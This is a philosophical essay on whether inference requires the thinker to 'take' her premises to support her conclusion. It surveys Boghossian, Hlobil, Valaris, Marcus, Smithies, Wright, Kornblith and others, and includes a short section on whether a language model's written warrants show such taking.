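Boghossian responds to the egress regress by comparing the thinker to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This intention is general and conditional, as a taking may be, but it controls his strokes without his having to infer which stroke to play as each ball arrives.

The speed of the game doesn't prove that the tennis player makes no inference. In *What is inference?* Boghossian pointed out that an inference can become so automatic that no thought seems to come between receiving an email and answering it, yet it may still be an inference. Ryle's argument gives a better reason to agree with Boghossian that the player makes no inference. If the player had to infer what to do before acting on any intention, and if inferring is also an action, as Boghossian holds, he would never hit a ball.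 Some general states must therefore guide people without inference, but it doesn't follow that takings are among them.

The tennis case may not involve a taking at all. The player has decided in advance what to do, and he sees when to do it. He may have no opinion about whether a ball on his left is a good reason for a backhand. Perhaps his coach told him to play that way and he never asked why. Boghossian could reply that the player treats the ball's position as a reason, just as someone who follows the email rule treats the arrival of an email as one. But the player does this simply by having the intention, without a separate view about what supports what.

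The difference matters because an intention is directed at acting. If the player sees the ball coming to his left and makes no move, although nothing prevents him, we begin to doubt that he intended to hit a backhand. A view about support isn't tied to action in the same way. The Tortoise agrees that A and B support Z but still doesn't conclude Z. He may be insincere or irrational, but it is much less clear that he lacks the view.

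Boghossian can improve the comparison by adding the thinker's aim, which on his account is to figure out what she has reason to believe. We can understand this aim as an intention to believe whatever her premises support. Her taking then corresponds to the player's seeing the ball come to his left. She takes the rain to support the conclusion that the streets are wet, and because she has the aim, she draws that conclusion. On this version, the aim moves her, so the taking doesn't have to do so by itself. The aim no more requires an inference than the player's intention does.

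This version seems to stop the egress regress, but it requires the woman's step from her aim and her taking to her conclusion to be rational even though she doesn't take it to be a good one. Wright thinks that if we have to accept rational steps of this kind somewhere, we have no reason to deny that inference itself can be such a step, so he would drop the taking condition. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) suggest that the regress could stop elsewhere. They hold that inference is at its core a transition guided by a rule built into the mind's architecture, and that such a transition is enough for an implicit kind of taking. Boghossian can answer Wright with his argument that responsibility requires an aim and a taking. The regresses don't refute the taking condition, but its defenders need some such argument to show why the step that the thinker doesn't take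 to be good should come after the taking and not before it.

### Writing down the warrant

We can put the Tortoise's challenge to a language model. Suppose a user tells a model to explain why the premises support each conclusion before stating it. When the user asks about the streets, the model writes the two premises and then a warrant, a sentence stating that the premises support the conclusion because any argument of that form is valid. Then it writes that the streets are wet.

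The warrant is now in the model's input and may well make "wet" more probable. But the model still has to get from the premises and the warrant to the conclusion, and the warrant is only about the premises. If the user asks for a second warrant, the model can write that the premises and the first warrant together support the conclusion, but it then has to get to the conclusion from a text that is one sentence longer. However many warrants the model writes, no written warrant governs what happens in the forward passes that follow the last one and produce the conclusion.

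The user might try to avoid this with a single sentence that covers every step, such as "Every step in this answer, including the next one, is a good one." This sentence describes the final step, but the model still has to make that step. How the sentence affects what comes next depends on how the model processes it, as with every other sentence in the input. Putting the warrant after the conclusion wouldn't help either, because the model would already have made the transition.

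A written warrant is therefore weak evidence that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion. The model may write the warrant because similar sentences often come before conclusions in its training data, and the warrant may have no effect on the conclusion that follows. The same explanation could apply to a second or third warrant, so adding more does little to strengthen the evidence. Equally, a model that writes only "The streets are wet" might have a taking somewhere in its activations. If researchers alter a warrant and the conclusion changes, the warrant made a difference, but perhaps only as another premise.

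The same is true of people who write down their reasoning. Boghossian mentions proofs that are too long to do in one's head, so a mathematician has to write down the steps and look them over. Beside each line she may note which rule and which earlier lines justify it. Each note gives her something more to read, and eventually she has to see that a line follows without a further note. A student who understands none of the proof can copy the whole page, including the notes. On Boghossian's view, the mathematician has intuitions that the student lacks, but nobody could tell this from the two pages. If a model has anything that plays the same role as these intuitions, it has to be in the computation that produces the text.

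## What kind of mental state could taking be?

Boghossian stops the ingress regress by holding that a basic taking comes from intuition. Among other defenders of the taking condition, some think taking is a belief and others think it isn't a separate state. Hlobil (2019), in *Inferring by Attaching Force*, proposes two criteria for choosing between these accounts, based on what a taking commits the thinker to and where she can get it.

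### Commitment and testimony

The commitment criterion comes from the horoscope reader's absurd denial that her horoscope supports her conclusion. Hlobil adds that the reader would also be irrational if she only suspended judgment and said, "I will pass, but for all I know that's a bad inference." If she is conscious of both the inference and the doubt, she will feel the conflict. Hlobil therefore requires that a taking always commit the thinker to her inference being good. McHugh and Way, who try to explain the absurdity without taking, would see no need for this criterion.

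The testimony criterion is that nobody can acquire a taking just by accepting what someone else says. Boghossian had already said this of basic takings. Hlobil uses it to test every account, and his example involves the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Hardy remarked that he had come in a cab with the dull number 1729, and Ramanujan replied that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Suppose that Ramanujan inferred this in one step from the number of the cab, and that he assures Hardy that the premise supports the conclusion. Hardy can trust him and reach the same conclusion, but his inference is different from Ramanujan's because it needs Ramanujan's assurance as a second premise.

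In *We Cannot Infer by Accepting Testimony*, Hlobil describes students who can follow a recipe for proofs by mathematical induction without grasping why such proofs work. A teacher's assurance that they work doesn't enable the students to reason by induction, but a good explanation may. Hlobil concludes that the students had failed to see or understand how the premises and the conclusion are connected, and that each student has to see or understand this for himself.

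One could object that Hardy lacks only a disposition to move from one thought to the other. Hlobil asks us to imagine that neuroscientists install this disposition just as Hardy accepts Ramanujan's assurance. He finds it no more plausible that Hardy now makes Ramanujan's inference. This verdict is less secure than the original. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that the core of inference is a transition guided by a built-in rule. They might therefore say that Hardy does infer, provided that the neuroscientists gave him a rule for numbers in general.

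### A belief about support

Belief easily meets the commitment criterion. If the woman who remembers the rain believes that it supports her conclusion, she can't consistently deny that it does. Valaris prefers belief for the further reason that beliefs can be unjustified. He needs this to find fault with Tom's inference from the spots on Bob's face.

Valaris also has an answer to the egress regress. He holds that to believe something is to rule out the ways for things to be in which it is false. Alma believes that the roses are red, so she has ruled out every way for things to be in which they are not red, but she hasn't yet considered whether they are coloured. When she does, she sees that they can't be red without being coloured, and she rules out that combination too. The roses are coloured in every way for things to be that she has left open. Since she already believes the premise, coming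 to believe that the conclusion follows is the same thing as coming to believe the conclusion, and she needs no further inference. She also recognises that the combination is impossible without inferring it, much as an experienced chess player sees what a position allows without deriving it from the rules.

Matthew Boyle, commenting on Valaris's paper, doubts that ruling out a combination amounts to taking one thing to follow from others. Valaris gives an example of what Boyle may mean. Roses can't be red and violets blue without 1 + 1 equalling 2, because 1 + 1 must equal 2. But nobody would normally take the sum to follow from the colours of the flowers. Valaris replies that if someone did accept the sum because she recognised that its denial was inconsistent with those colours, we should count this as reasoning, however bizarre. But this reply relies on "because", and the taking was supposed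 to help explain what "because" means in inference.

The testimony criterion is a greater threat. Hardy can come to believe that the premise supports the conclusion by trusting Ramanujan. If taking were a belief, Hardy would then take the premise to support the conclusion, and he could make Ramanujan's inference in one step.

A defender of the belief view could say that only a belief with the right origin counts as a taking. Some judgments do depend on their origin. People who call *Guernica* a great painting only because a critic said so have not made an aesthetic judgment, since that has to rest on their own experience of the painting. But Hlobil thinks the only experience that could play this part in inference is an intuition, which the belief view was meant to avoid. Valaris has since proposed that takings must come from what he calls deduction, a process distinct from reasoning. This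 excludes Hardy's belief, but it leaves deduction to explain much of what the belief view meant to explain by appealing to belief.

### Broome's linking belief

Broome also thinks that a person who reasons believes that her conclusion follows from her premises. He calls this a linking belief. In his example, someone believes that platypuses lay eggs and that if they lay eggs they are not mammals. She operates on these two propositions, following the rule of modus ponens, to derive the proposition that platypuses are not mammals. (The second premise and the conclusion are false.) Her linking belief is implicit, and is not a third proposition for her to operate on. According to Broome, whom Hlobil quotes, it consists in a complex disposition to do such things as form the new belief, and for this to "seem right".

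Having the linking belief already means being disposed to take the step and to find it right, so the thinker doesn't have to consult the belief or infer anything from it. This fits Broome's answer to the regress, which is that some rule-following must involve no reasoning and must not depend on a belief that one should act in that way. The thinker also doesn't have to approve of each step as she takes it, since Broome requires only that the step seem correct to her relative to the rule or, if it doesn't, that she be disposed to correct herself.

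Valaris objects to the rule itself, which Broome states as "From p and (if p then q), to derive q". To derive q is to come to believe q by reasoning, so the rule is about the thinker's beliefs, although she is thinking about platypuses, not her beliefs. Without any mention of beliefs, the rule becomes a statement about what is evidence for what, which isn't an instruction. Broome can reply that a person who follows a rule by disposition need not represent it, so it doesn't matter that a philosopher has to mention beliefs to state the rule.

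That reply relies more on the disposition, so it again faces Boghossian's objection that a mere disposition leaves out the thinker's view of the step. Broome's disposition includes such a view only because the step seems right to the thinker, so his account depends on what this seeming can explain.

### Intuition

Several philosophers hold that the taking is a seeming of this kind. Elijah Chudnoff, whom Marcus quotes, describes an intuition as an experience in which something seems true to you and you also seem to be aware of what makes it true. In Sinan Dogramaci's version, when he believes that dolphins are mammals and that all mammals are born live, it seems to him, in light of those beliefs, that dolphins are born live. This intuition isn't about support, so a child could have one like it without being able to think that one thing supports another.

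Intuitions stop the ingress regress and also meet the testimony criterion, since Ramanujan can't give Hardy the intuition that the conclusion follows just by telling him that it does. Hlobil thinks this gives the intuition view an advantage over both the belief view and the rejection of taking. Chris Tucker, another commentator on Valaris, adds that an intuition can justify a conclusion without a belief about support. Suppose someone believes "not Q" and "if not P, then Q", has an intuition that together they entail P, and believes P as a result. Tucker sees no reason to deny that this person has inferred P just because he hasn't also formed the belief that they entail it. Tucker thinks Tom's conclusion is unjustified because the spots by themselves are not evidence of death, so we don't need to find fault with his taking.

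But Hlobil argues that intuitions fail the commitment criterion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. A person who knows about the illusion still sees one line as longer, and she isn't irrational to believe that they are equal. Similarly, it may still seem to her that there are more natural numbers than even numbers after she has learned that there are not. If a person can rationally have an intuition that she believes is false, an intuition about support can't explain why it is always irrational to make an inference while believing that it is bad.

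A defender could answer that the thinker has not only had an intuition but relied on it. If someone relies on how a line looks in believing that it is longer than another, while judging that its look is deceptive, she is irrational too, even though the look alone doesn't commit her to anything. This answer seems fair to me, but it moves the commitment from the intuition to relying on it, which is the inferring.

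Marcus finds a gap in the same place. A thinker who has her premises and her intuition still has to reach the conclusion. If she must appreciate that the premises and the intuition together support it, the egress regress begins. He also points out that people believe things on the basis of other things for years without constantly experiencing an intuition for each such belief.

Hlobil considers combining the two views, so that the taking would be a belief about support that is based on an intuition. This would satisfy both criteria. He sets the combined view aside because it would make it harder to explain why inferring requires something so complicated. This difficulty is a reason against the view but doesn't refute it.

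### Inferential force

Hlobil's own proposal begins with judgment. Frege held that to judge is to acknowledge a thought as true. If this acknowledgment were a second judgment, that the thought is true, it would need a third, and so on, so it must instead be a feature of how the person relates to the thought when she judges it. Hlobil describes judging as attaching "doxastic force" to a proposition. He proposes that inferring is attaching a different force, "inferential force", to a whole argument, a set of premises together with a conclusion. To take the premises to support the conclusion is to attach this force.

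The regresses then don't start, because the taking and the inferring are the same act. Hlobil also claims that it is impossible, and not just irrational, to believe the premises, attach inferential force to the argument, and yet not believe the conclusion. This helps with a case Tucker brings against Valaris. Someone puzzling over a paradox may believe every premise and see that they entail an unacceptable conclusion, without believing the conclusion. Hlobil can say that she believes the conclusion follows but has not inferred it.

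Inferential force meets the testimony criterion because testimony conveys propositions, and an argument with a force attached is not a proposition. It meets the commitment criterion because the act itself conflicts with doubt. A person who judges that it rained is in conflict with herself if she also believes that it didn't, without needing a third belief. Jack, who infers from Jill's bicycle that she is behind another tree, would feel the tension if he came to think that the bicycle had nothing to do with where she is, even if he lacked the concept of support.

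The trouble is that Hlobil describes inferential force almost entirely by what it has to do. On this account, inferring conflicts with doubt about the inference because inferring is the kind of act that conflicts with such doubt. The comparison with judgment makes this easier to accept, since explanations of judgment seem to end at a similar point. But the comparison doesn't tell us how to recognise inferential force in a thinker, apart from the conflict it was introduced to explain. Hlobil also gives up the "because" in Boghossian's condition, since the taking can't cause the drawing of the conclusion if the two are the same act.

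### An aspect of believing

Kietzmann (2018), in *Inference and the taking condition*, holds that the taking is part of the belief that results from the inference. He rejects attempts to rescue the condition by appealing to rule-following or by finding a harmless role for a separate belief that the premises support the conclusion. In his view, to believe something is to take it to be true and to take oneself to believe it. When someone holds the belief because of an inference, believing it also includes taking their reasons to support it.

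The two neighbours from the first example both believe that the streets are wet. On Kietzmann's account, their beliefs differ in what they include as well as in what caused them. The woman's belief includes her taking the rain to support it, while the man's, which comes from looking out of the window, does not. Because this taking is part of her belief, she has no extra belief to infer beforehand or reason from, so neither regress begins. The account also seems to meet both of Hlobil's criteria. Ramanujan can give Hardy a belief with the same content as his own, but he can't make Hardy hold it for the same reason. And the woman can't doubt that the rain supports her belief without being at odds with the belief itself.

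Boyle similarly suggests that rational thinkers hold their conclusions "comprehendingly", which is a manner of thinking and not a further thought. He admits that the adverb names the phenomenon without clarifying it.

A taking of this kind seems unable to lead anyone to a conclusion. If the taking is an aspect of the woman's belief that the streets are wet, it doesn't exist until she has that belief. It may explain what it is for her to hold the belief for a reason, but it doesn't seem to explain how she came to hold it. Kietzmann could say that inferring is simply coming to hold a belief with this aspect. That would bring him close to Hlobil, and he too would have to give up the idea that the taking comes first and causes the conclusion.

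### Consciousness of necessity

Marcus wants to keep the whole of Boghossian's condition, including the "because". He starts with an example of contradictory beliefs. A professor is packing her children's bags for school when she gets a message that the school is closed that day. She broods over the writing time she will lose and carries on packing. She believes both that her children are going to school and that they are not, but only because she is distracted. If she had both beliefs in mind at once, she could not keep them, because she understands that they can't both be true. By having a belief in mind, Marcus means that the person can't adopt the opposite belief without changing her mind, not that the belief is present in phenomenal consciousness.

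Marcus argues that there are also things a person must believe. If the woman has in mind both that it rained and that if it rained the streets are wet, she must believe that they are wet, unless she gives up a premise. Anyone who understands a conditional knows that if it and its antecedent are true, so is its consequent. Marcus identifies her taking with this understanding. It is part of grasping the premises, so she doesn't have to infer it, and in such a case coming to believe the conclusion consists in nothing more than this understanding.

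Marcus thinks that only an account of this kind can exclude deviant causes. A demon could make someone believe whatever her beliefs necessitate, because they necessitate it, without her inferring anything. Adding a belief or an intuition about support as another cause doesn't help, since the demon could exploit that too. But if her appreciation of the support itself brings about the conclusion, the demon can't intervene between them.

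The account also explains why testimony fails, as Marcus shows with an example from Chudnoff. Smith, who is no mathematician, knows that a certain cone and cylinder have the same base and height. He can infer that the cylinder encloses more, because an ordinary understanding of the two shapes is enough to see it. He can't infer from the same fact alone that it encloses three times as much. If a friend tells him that it does, he gains a premise but no better understanding of cones. The account also meets the commitment criterion, because a thinker who finds that the conclusion must be true can't also doubt that it follows.

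The idea that a conclusion seems necessary to the thinker fits some inferences better than others. A scientist whose evidence only makes his hypothesis probable doesn't seem to think that it must be true. Marcus suggests that a person who infers from the evidence that the sun rises every day rules out bizarre alternatives, so that to her the conclusion must be true. People may think about the sun this way, but the scientist still considers the alternatives possible and draws his conclusion anyway. Marcus says that someone who makes a bad inference has only an illusion of understanding. We would then need to know how an illusion can make it impossible to withhold belief.

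Even modus ponens may not compel everyone who understands it. Valaris adapts a case from the philosopher Vann McGee. Suppose that before the 2016 American election a voter believed that a Democrat would win. He also believed that if a Democrat won, then if Hillary Clinton didn't win, Bernie Sanders would. He might still not have believed that if Clinton didn't win, Sanders would, because the most likely winner in that case was a Republican. Valaris finds nothing incoherent in this. The voter seems to understand conditionals and to have both premises in mind, yet he doesn't believe the conclusion. Marcus says that his main point doesn't depend on modus ponens, and he could restrict the compulsion to simple conditionals like the one about rain. He would still need to explain what it is for beliefs to be in mind together, and he accepts that his view's success depends on this.

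### Does taking concern the thinker's own beliefs?

These philosophers also disagree about what the thinker takes to be so. *Inference and Self-Knowledge* distinguishes a minimal view from a robust one. On the minimal view, the woman only has to think about rain and streets, and whether one supports a conclusion about the other. On the robust view, she must also know, or be in a position to know, her attitudes towards those propositions. Ram Neta's account is robust: as Hlobil summarises it, to infer Q from P is to judge, roughly, that P and Q are true and that one's belief in P justifies one's belief in Q. Kietzmann's account also involves the thinker's own beliefs, since he holds that everyone who believes something takes herself to believe it.

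Valaris supports the minimal view by arguing that a person who reasons about the streets attends to the streets, not to her beliefs. If she relied on the thought that she may believe q whenever she may believe p and "if p then q", she would reach a conclusion about what she may believe, and would need another step to reach one about the streets. Zoe Jenkin replies that a thinker can appreciate how things in the world are related by appreciating how her beliefs about them are related. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how the thinker gets from a conclusion about what she may believe to one about the streets.

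The robust view doesn't solve the problem of the detective, who has the minimal taking but hasn't inferred the butler's guilt from the fingerprints. It adds that a thinker who infers must also regard the evidence as her reason for the belief. But the detective may deceive himself into thinking that the fingerprints persuaded him. He would then have the robust taking and still not have inferred anything from the fingerprints, because his belief would not be based on them, even though he thinks it is.

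*Inferring as a way of knowing* (2021) gives such thoughts a more limited role. On this account, a person normally infers when some of her beliefs rationally cause another, in a way that does or could produce knowledge. She can also infer when the causation is deviant, provided that it leads her to believe, mistakenly, that it was rational. Inferring therefore requires a view about her own beliefs only in the deviant cases.

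*Inference and Self-Knowledge* (2021) concludes that the arguments for the taking condition don't justify the robust view, and this holds for most of the arguments discussed earlier. The mathematician and the scientist differ in how they take their premises to bear on their conclusions, but we can describe that difference without mentioning what either thinks about their own beliefs. The argument from responsibility is more promising for the robust view, since people who act usually know what they are doing. But the woman could know that she is working out whether the streets are wet without having a view about which of her beliefs justifies which.

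The table shows how each account does on Hlobil's criteria and what any system, human or not, would need to satisfy that account. Whichever account is correct, the robust view also requires the system to represent its own beliefs.

| What taking is | Is it beyond the reach of testimony? | Does it commit the thinker? | What a system would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief about support | No | Yes | A belief-like state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion and does not serve as another premise |
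| A linking belief that consists in a disposition | Yes, if the step must seem right | Not always | A disposition to take steps that fit a rule, for which those steps seem right, and a disposition to correct steps that do not |
| An intuition | Yes | No, unless relying on it adds a commitment | A seeming, not reached by inference, that the premises support the conclusion or that the conclusion is true in their light |
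| Inferential force | Yes | Yes | An act directed at a whole argument that conflicts with doubt about the argument and excludes believing the premises without the conclusion |
| An aspect of believing | Apparently | Apparently | A self-conscious grasp of its own beliefs, which includes taking its reasons to support them |
| Consciousness of necessity | Yes | Yes | An understanding of its premises that, when it holds them in mind together, makes it impossible not to believe the conclusion |

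## Can there be inference without taking?

Philosophers who disagree about what taking is may still agree that inference requires it. Their critics deny that inference requires taking. If the critics are right, a system could infer even if it lacked intuition, inferential force and any belief about support.

### Knowledge that seems to need inference but not taking

In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that people, toddlers and pets know many things that they could have learned only by inference. He also argues that in many of these cases they don't represent the premises as supporting the conclusion. If both claims are true, inference doesn't require taking.

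In one of Smithies's examples, you have planned a bicycle ride with a friend and hear a forecast of rain. You know from experience that this friend cancels when it rains, so you conclude that the ride is off, without recalling what you know about the friend. You could also go to bed wondering how your friend will react and wake up knowing. Smithies also mentions a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog that shows it knows who is at the door by grabbing a ball to play catch.

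Boghossian has suggested that people who wake up with an answer may have only a reliable belief, which Smithies considers a needless concession to scepticism. He has also suggested that their past experience simply causes the answer to strike them as true, without their inferring anything from it. Smithies replies that the earlier beliefs do more than cause the later one, because whether you know the conclusion depends on whether you knew the premises, as it does in inference. If you had only guessed that your friend cancels in the rain, you wouldn't wake up knowing that the ride was off.

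Boghossian's better reply is that the taking is tacit. He compares it with operating a lift. Once you have learned the rules, they guide you even when you press the buttons with your mind on other things. Smithies grants that adults usually have a standing belief that their premises support their conclusions, but he doubts that this belief always guides the inference. People sometimes find out what premises support by supposing that they are true and seeing what they are inclined to conclude. They then believe that the premises support the conclusion because they are inclined to infer it.

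Smithies also finds a conflict within Boghossian's view. Boghossian stops the ingress regress with intuitions, which are conscious and need no justification. A tacit belief about support has neither feature, so it can't stop the regress. Boghossian could answer that the thinker once had an intuition that justified the belief, and that the belief has since become tacit, like the rules for the lift. This would cover an adult's practised inferences. But it wouldn't cover rules that have guided people tacitly from the start, as Boghossian thinks the rules of reasoning probably have.

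The toddler example raises a different problem. As McHugh and Way also object, anyone who believes that one thing supports another needs some concept of support, such as the concept of a reason or of entailment. Boghossian speculates that children acquire a general concept of this kind, which they express with "so", at around three or four, and toddlers who can say only a few words are younger than that. Replacing the belief with an intuition about support doesn't help, because the intuition requires the same concept. A defender of the taking condition could turn to Dogramaci's kind of intuition, in which it seems to the child, in light of the noise at the door, that her father is home. But then nothing in her mind is about support, and it is unclear why her state should count as a taking.

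Boghossian can instead deny that the toddler infers, since nobody holds her responsible for her conclusion. Smithies answers that nobody holds toddlers responsible for their actions either, yet they act for reasons. Being responsible, unlike inferring, may require an ability to reflect. Boghossian set out to describe only the inferences for which we hold people responsible, so he could leave the toddler's case to another theory. That theory would have to explain how she knows from hearing the door that her father is home. If it does, it may also explain how adults know such things.

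### Reasons without thoughts about reasons

Inferring is only one way of responding to a reason. A child may choose chocolate ice cream because she likes it, or feel sad because she has lost a toy. Smithies points out that she doesn't have to think of her liking as a reason to choose, or of her loss as a reason to be sad. He asks why belief should be different. Boghossian can repeat that a perceptual belief just accepts what experience already presents, whereas a belief that it rained doesn't present the streets as wet. This leaves a gap in inference that a taking could fill. But there is also a gap between losing a toy and feeling sad, and the child crosses it without a taking.

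Wright builds his alternative on a similar comparison. A woman wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and heads for the kitchen. Her desire and belief fully explain what she does, even if she never thought about whether they were good reasons. Wright's "Simple Proposal" applies this to inference. A thinker infers a conclusion from premises when she accepts the premises and moves to accept the conclusion for the reason that she accepts them. That reason must completely explain the move, so someone who comes to believe in God partly because she wants the benefits of believing, as in Pascal's Wager, hasn't inferred that God exists. "Accepting" includes supposing something for the sake of argument, so the proposal also covers reasoning from premises the thinker doesn't believe.

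If thinkers needn't take their steps to be good, what do the rules of logic have to do with their inferences? Wright begins with a principle about action: people should do what they believe will satisfy their desires, unless there is an overriding reason not to. People occasionally fail to do this. But if someone was free to act and consistently failed to do it, we would have no basis for saying she had those desires and beliefs. She has to generally conform to the principle to have desires and beliefs at all, but she doesn't have to accept it.

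Wright suggests that the same goes for basic rules of inference. Jack sees Jill's bicycle against a tree and concludes by modus tollens (from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p") that she isn't hiding behind the tree. His beliefs about Jill and the bicycle explain his conclusion. Neither Jack nor any sub-personal part of him needs to accept modus tollens.

Bad inferences are harder for Wright to explain, as he admits. Some people regularly deny the antecedent, inferring "not q" from "if p then q" and "not p". Nobody has to conform to a fallacy to have beliefs, so something else must make these steps inferences. Wright can say only that the premises are the thinker's actual reasons, and he concedes that attempts to explain this idea in naturalistic terms have not succeeded.

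McHugh and Way can at least explain why such an inference is bad. A defender of the taking condition would say that the thinker wrongly takes her premises to support her conclusion. McHugh and Way say instead that inferring is an attempt to stay on track when acquiring new beliefs, and that an invalid step is a poor way of doing that even if it happens to lead to a truth. Besides the commitment they allow, they leave room for one other weak condition, that nobody can infer a conclusion while judging that the premises don't support it. A thinker could meet this condition without having any view about whether her premises support her conclusion.

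Boghossian could say that taking was meant to explain what Wright leaves unexplained. The Simple Proposal gives the right result for the depressive, who believes there is suffering in the world, but not for the reason that he is having fun. However, the proposal relies on the phrase "for the reason that", which is roughly what we wanted to understand.

Smithies has a good response, which builds on Boghossian's concession that a taking could cause a belief in the wrong way. Suppose the depressive takes his fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and this taking makes him believe, by association, that he is the King of Spain. He hasn't inferred that he is the King of Spain. But the same taking could also have led him, by association, to believe that the world is full of suffering. He would then believe the conclusion because he takes his premise to support it, but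 he wouldn't have inferred it. Since Boghossian can't say what the right way for a taking to cause a belief is, both sides leave the drawing of a conclusion unexplained, and Boghossian also requires a taking.

### The frog and the plover

Hilary Kornblith's account in *On Reflection* (2012) is designed to cover animals. Boghossian quotes its main examples. A frog flicks its tongue at a passing fly, but also at a piece of birdshot rolled in front of it, and keeps doing so with each new piece. A nesting piping plover, by contrast, learns. When a possible predator approaches, the bird pretends to have a broken wing to lure the intruder away from the nest. It stops doing this for a person who walks by every day without disturbing the nest, but starts again if a stranger takes the same path.

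Kornblith concludes that the plover combines new information with old, and that this is reasoning, because its representational states interact on the basis of their content. He says the same of Ben, who believes he can get home by turning left on Main Street, but then sees that construction has blocked the route. Ben changes his mind about the road without first thinking about his beliefs or whether they are consistent.

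Boghossian doubts that the plover has beliefs. He thinks the frog follows a wired-in rule with one condition and the plover a slightly more complicated one, roughly "if there is an intruder and it isn't a familiar harmless one, display". A burglar alarm also passes from one informational state to another on the basis of content, as does the part of the brain that deepens your breathing when it detects too much carbon dioxide in the blood. Kornblith could reply that only beliefs count, which would exclude the alarm and the breathing. But it would not exclude the depressive, whose association is sensitive to content and so still counts as an inference on this definition.

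The plover's change of behaviour gives Kornblith a better argument. The plover stops its display when it gets evidence that the walker is harmless. The depressive's gloomy thought would still follow even if he were fully convinced that his fun is no sign of anyone's suffering. The plover seems to differ from the depressive in being sensitive to evidence, not just to content. But Kornblith's definition mentions only content, and a more elaborate wired-in rule could make a bird respond to evidence too.

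### Rules built into the architecture

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that Kornblith's definition misses the difference between inference and other transitions that follow rules. They define a bare inferential transition from one state to another by three conditions:

1. Both states are discursive, meaning that they have parts arranged like the words in a sentence.
2. The system has a rule built into its architecture, and the structure of the starting state satisfies the "if" part of the rule while the structure of the resulting state satisfies its "then" part.
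3. No intervening factor is responsible for the transition.

A sentence about a banana has a correct division into words, and cutting it elsewhere leaves meaningless scraps, whereas any piece of a picture of a banana still depicts something. The rules in question depend on the kind of structure the sentence has. Someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will go on to think that Bertha is a cow, because of a rule that applies to any thought with an adjective and a noun in those positions.

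A rule is built into a system's architecture if, other things being equal, the system will produce a state that satisfies the rule's "then" part whenever a state satisfies its "if" part. No part of the system has to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress doesn't begin. "Other things being equal" allows for failures of memory or a blow to the head, but not for the thinker holding back because she dislikes the conclusion's implications, since beliefs and desires can't interfere with the architecture. A system may even have a rule it seldom conforms to, if such failures are common, because having the rule depends on what the system would do without them.

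The rule must also depend only on logical words such as "if" and "not", whatever else the thoughts are about. Suppose a system has a routine that only takes it from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet". This is a rule but not a logical one, so the system isn't inferring when it follows it. The account therefore excludes the creature wired to accept Fermat's Last Theorem whenever it accepts the axioms of arithmetic. It also implies that the woman who remembers the rain infers that the streets are wet only if she uses the belief that if it rained, the streets are wet. Similarly, a person who moves from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" either uses a belief that red things are coloured or is merely associating. This is a strong claim, whereas Valaris thinks that Alma can simply see that her red roses must be coloured.

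Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish inference from association by what it takes to stop a transition. If you learn that bananas are really red and that pranksters have been deceiving you, you will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But suppose an experiment has made you think of the sun's eventual explosion whenever you think of Donald Trump being president. Learning that the two are unconnected won't break the association. You would have to encounter each thought repeatedly without the other.

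They also cite evidence that people follow logical rules without being aware of it. In a study by Reverberi and colleagues, people saw a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then p for a twentieth of a second between masking images, too briefly to notice. This made q easier to process. When q was flashed instead, p became no easier to process. This result fits modus ponens, which goes only from p to q, better than it fits an association between the two, which would normally work in both directions.

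Students who endure a harsh initiation to join a fraternity end up liking it more than students who join a similar fraternity without one. If they were only associating the fraternity with the unpleasantness, they should like it less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that each student believes he would be stupid to suffer for a mediocre group, believes he isn't stupid, and unconsciously infers that the group is excellent. The effect disappears in people who think they are stupid, as this explanation predicts, because they lack the second premise.

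This account deals well with the depressive. No logical rule leads from his having fun to the world's suffering, and only repeated fun without the gloomy thought would break the link. If he believed in the cosmic balance, he would reach the same thought by modus ponens, and he would be inferring. The account may also help with people who deny the antecedent, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the mind's built-in logic is respectable, so a mind's rules could include a bad one. Other mistakes would be malfunctions, or associations that look like inferences.

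The account is weaker on induction. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hope that inductive inferences are also sensitive to structure, with added operators for probability, and they cite work by Goodman and colleagues that models thought this way. If no such model is right, the account leaves out much of what people call reasoning, such as a scientist's inference from data to a hypothesis that the data make likely.

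Boghossian would object that the thinker doesn't do anything when her cognitive architecture produces the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that the step isn't an intentional act, though they think people can decide what to think about. They find it hard to imagine someone with nothing wrong with her attending to p and to "if p then q" and deciding not to conclude q. They leave open whether the thinker or only a subsystem follows the rule, so their account doesn't settle whether the thinker herself infers.

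Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do recognise something closer to what Boghossian wants. A logician who rejects modus ponens but whose mind still has the rule would make a bare inferential transition. She would move from the premises to the conclusion like everyone else, but she wouldn't endorse the step. In a rich inferential transition, the thinker is disposed to endorse the step by forming the thought "p, therefore q". This thought is stronger than "if p then q" because it includes the truth of p and q as well as a connection between them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call this disposition explicit taking, and hold that a bare transition involves only implicit taking. Neither has to be conscious. But in both cases the architecture produces the conclusion, and the disposition to endorse the step plays no part. Explicit taking therefore satisfies only half of Boghossian's condition, which also requires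 the thinker to draw the conclusion because of the taking.

### Similarity and unnoticed reasons

Cameron Buckner's *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019) attributes inference to animals without giving them sentence-like thoughts. It treats practical inferences as categorisation, in which an animal judges how similar its situation is to others it knows and acts on the result. In one of his examples, lions hunt giraffes. An adult giraffe can kill a lion with a kick, so a lion does well to be selective about which ones it attacks. On Buckner's view, the lion can recognise a particular giraffe as an opportunity by its overall similarity to earlier ones, without using a logical rule or thinking about what supports its judgement.

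Similarity is also one of the oldest principles of association, so Buckner needs something more to distinguish inference from association. He appeals to flexibility and control. Animals can be sensitive to how good a match is, even if they can't inspect how they arrived at it, and can hold back when it is poor. The depressive doesn't seem to categorise his evening as anything. His gloomy thought just follows, however well or badly the evening fits, so the account can exclude him. If he did see the evening as the kind that always ends in misery, and could be talked out of it by a relevant difference, it would be reasonable to say he was inferring.

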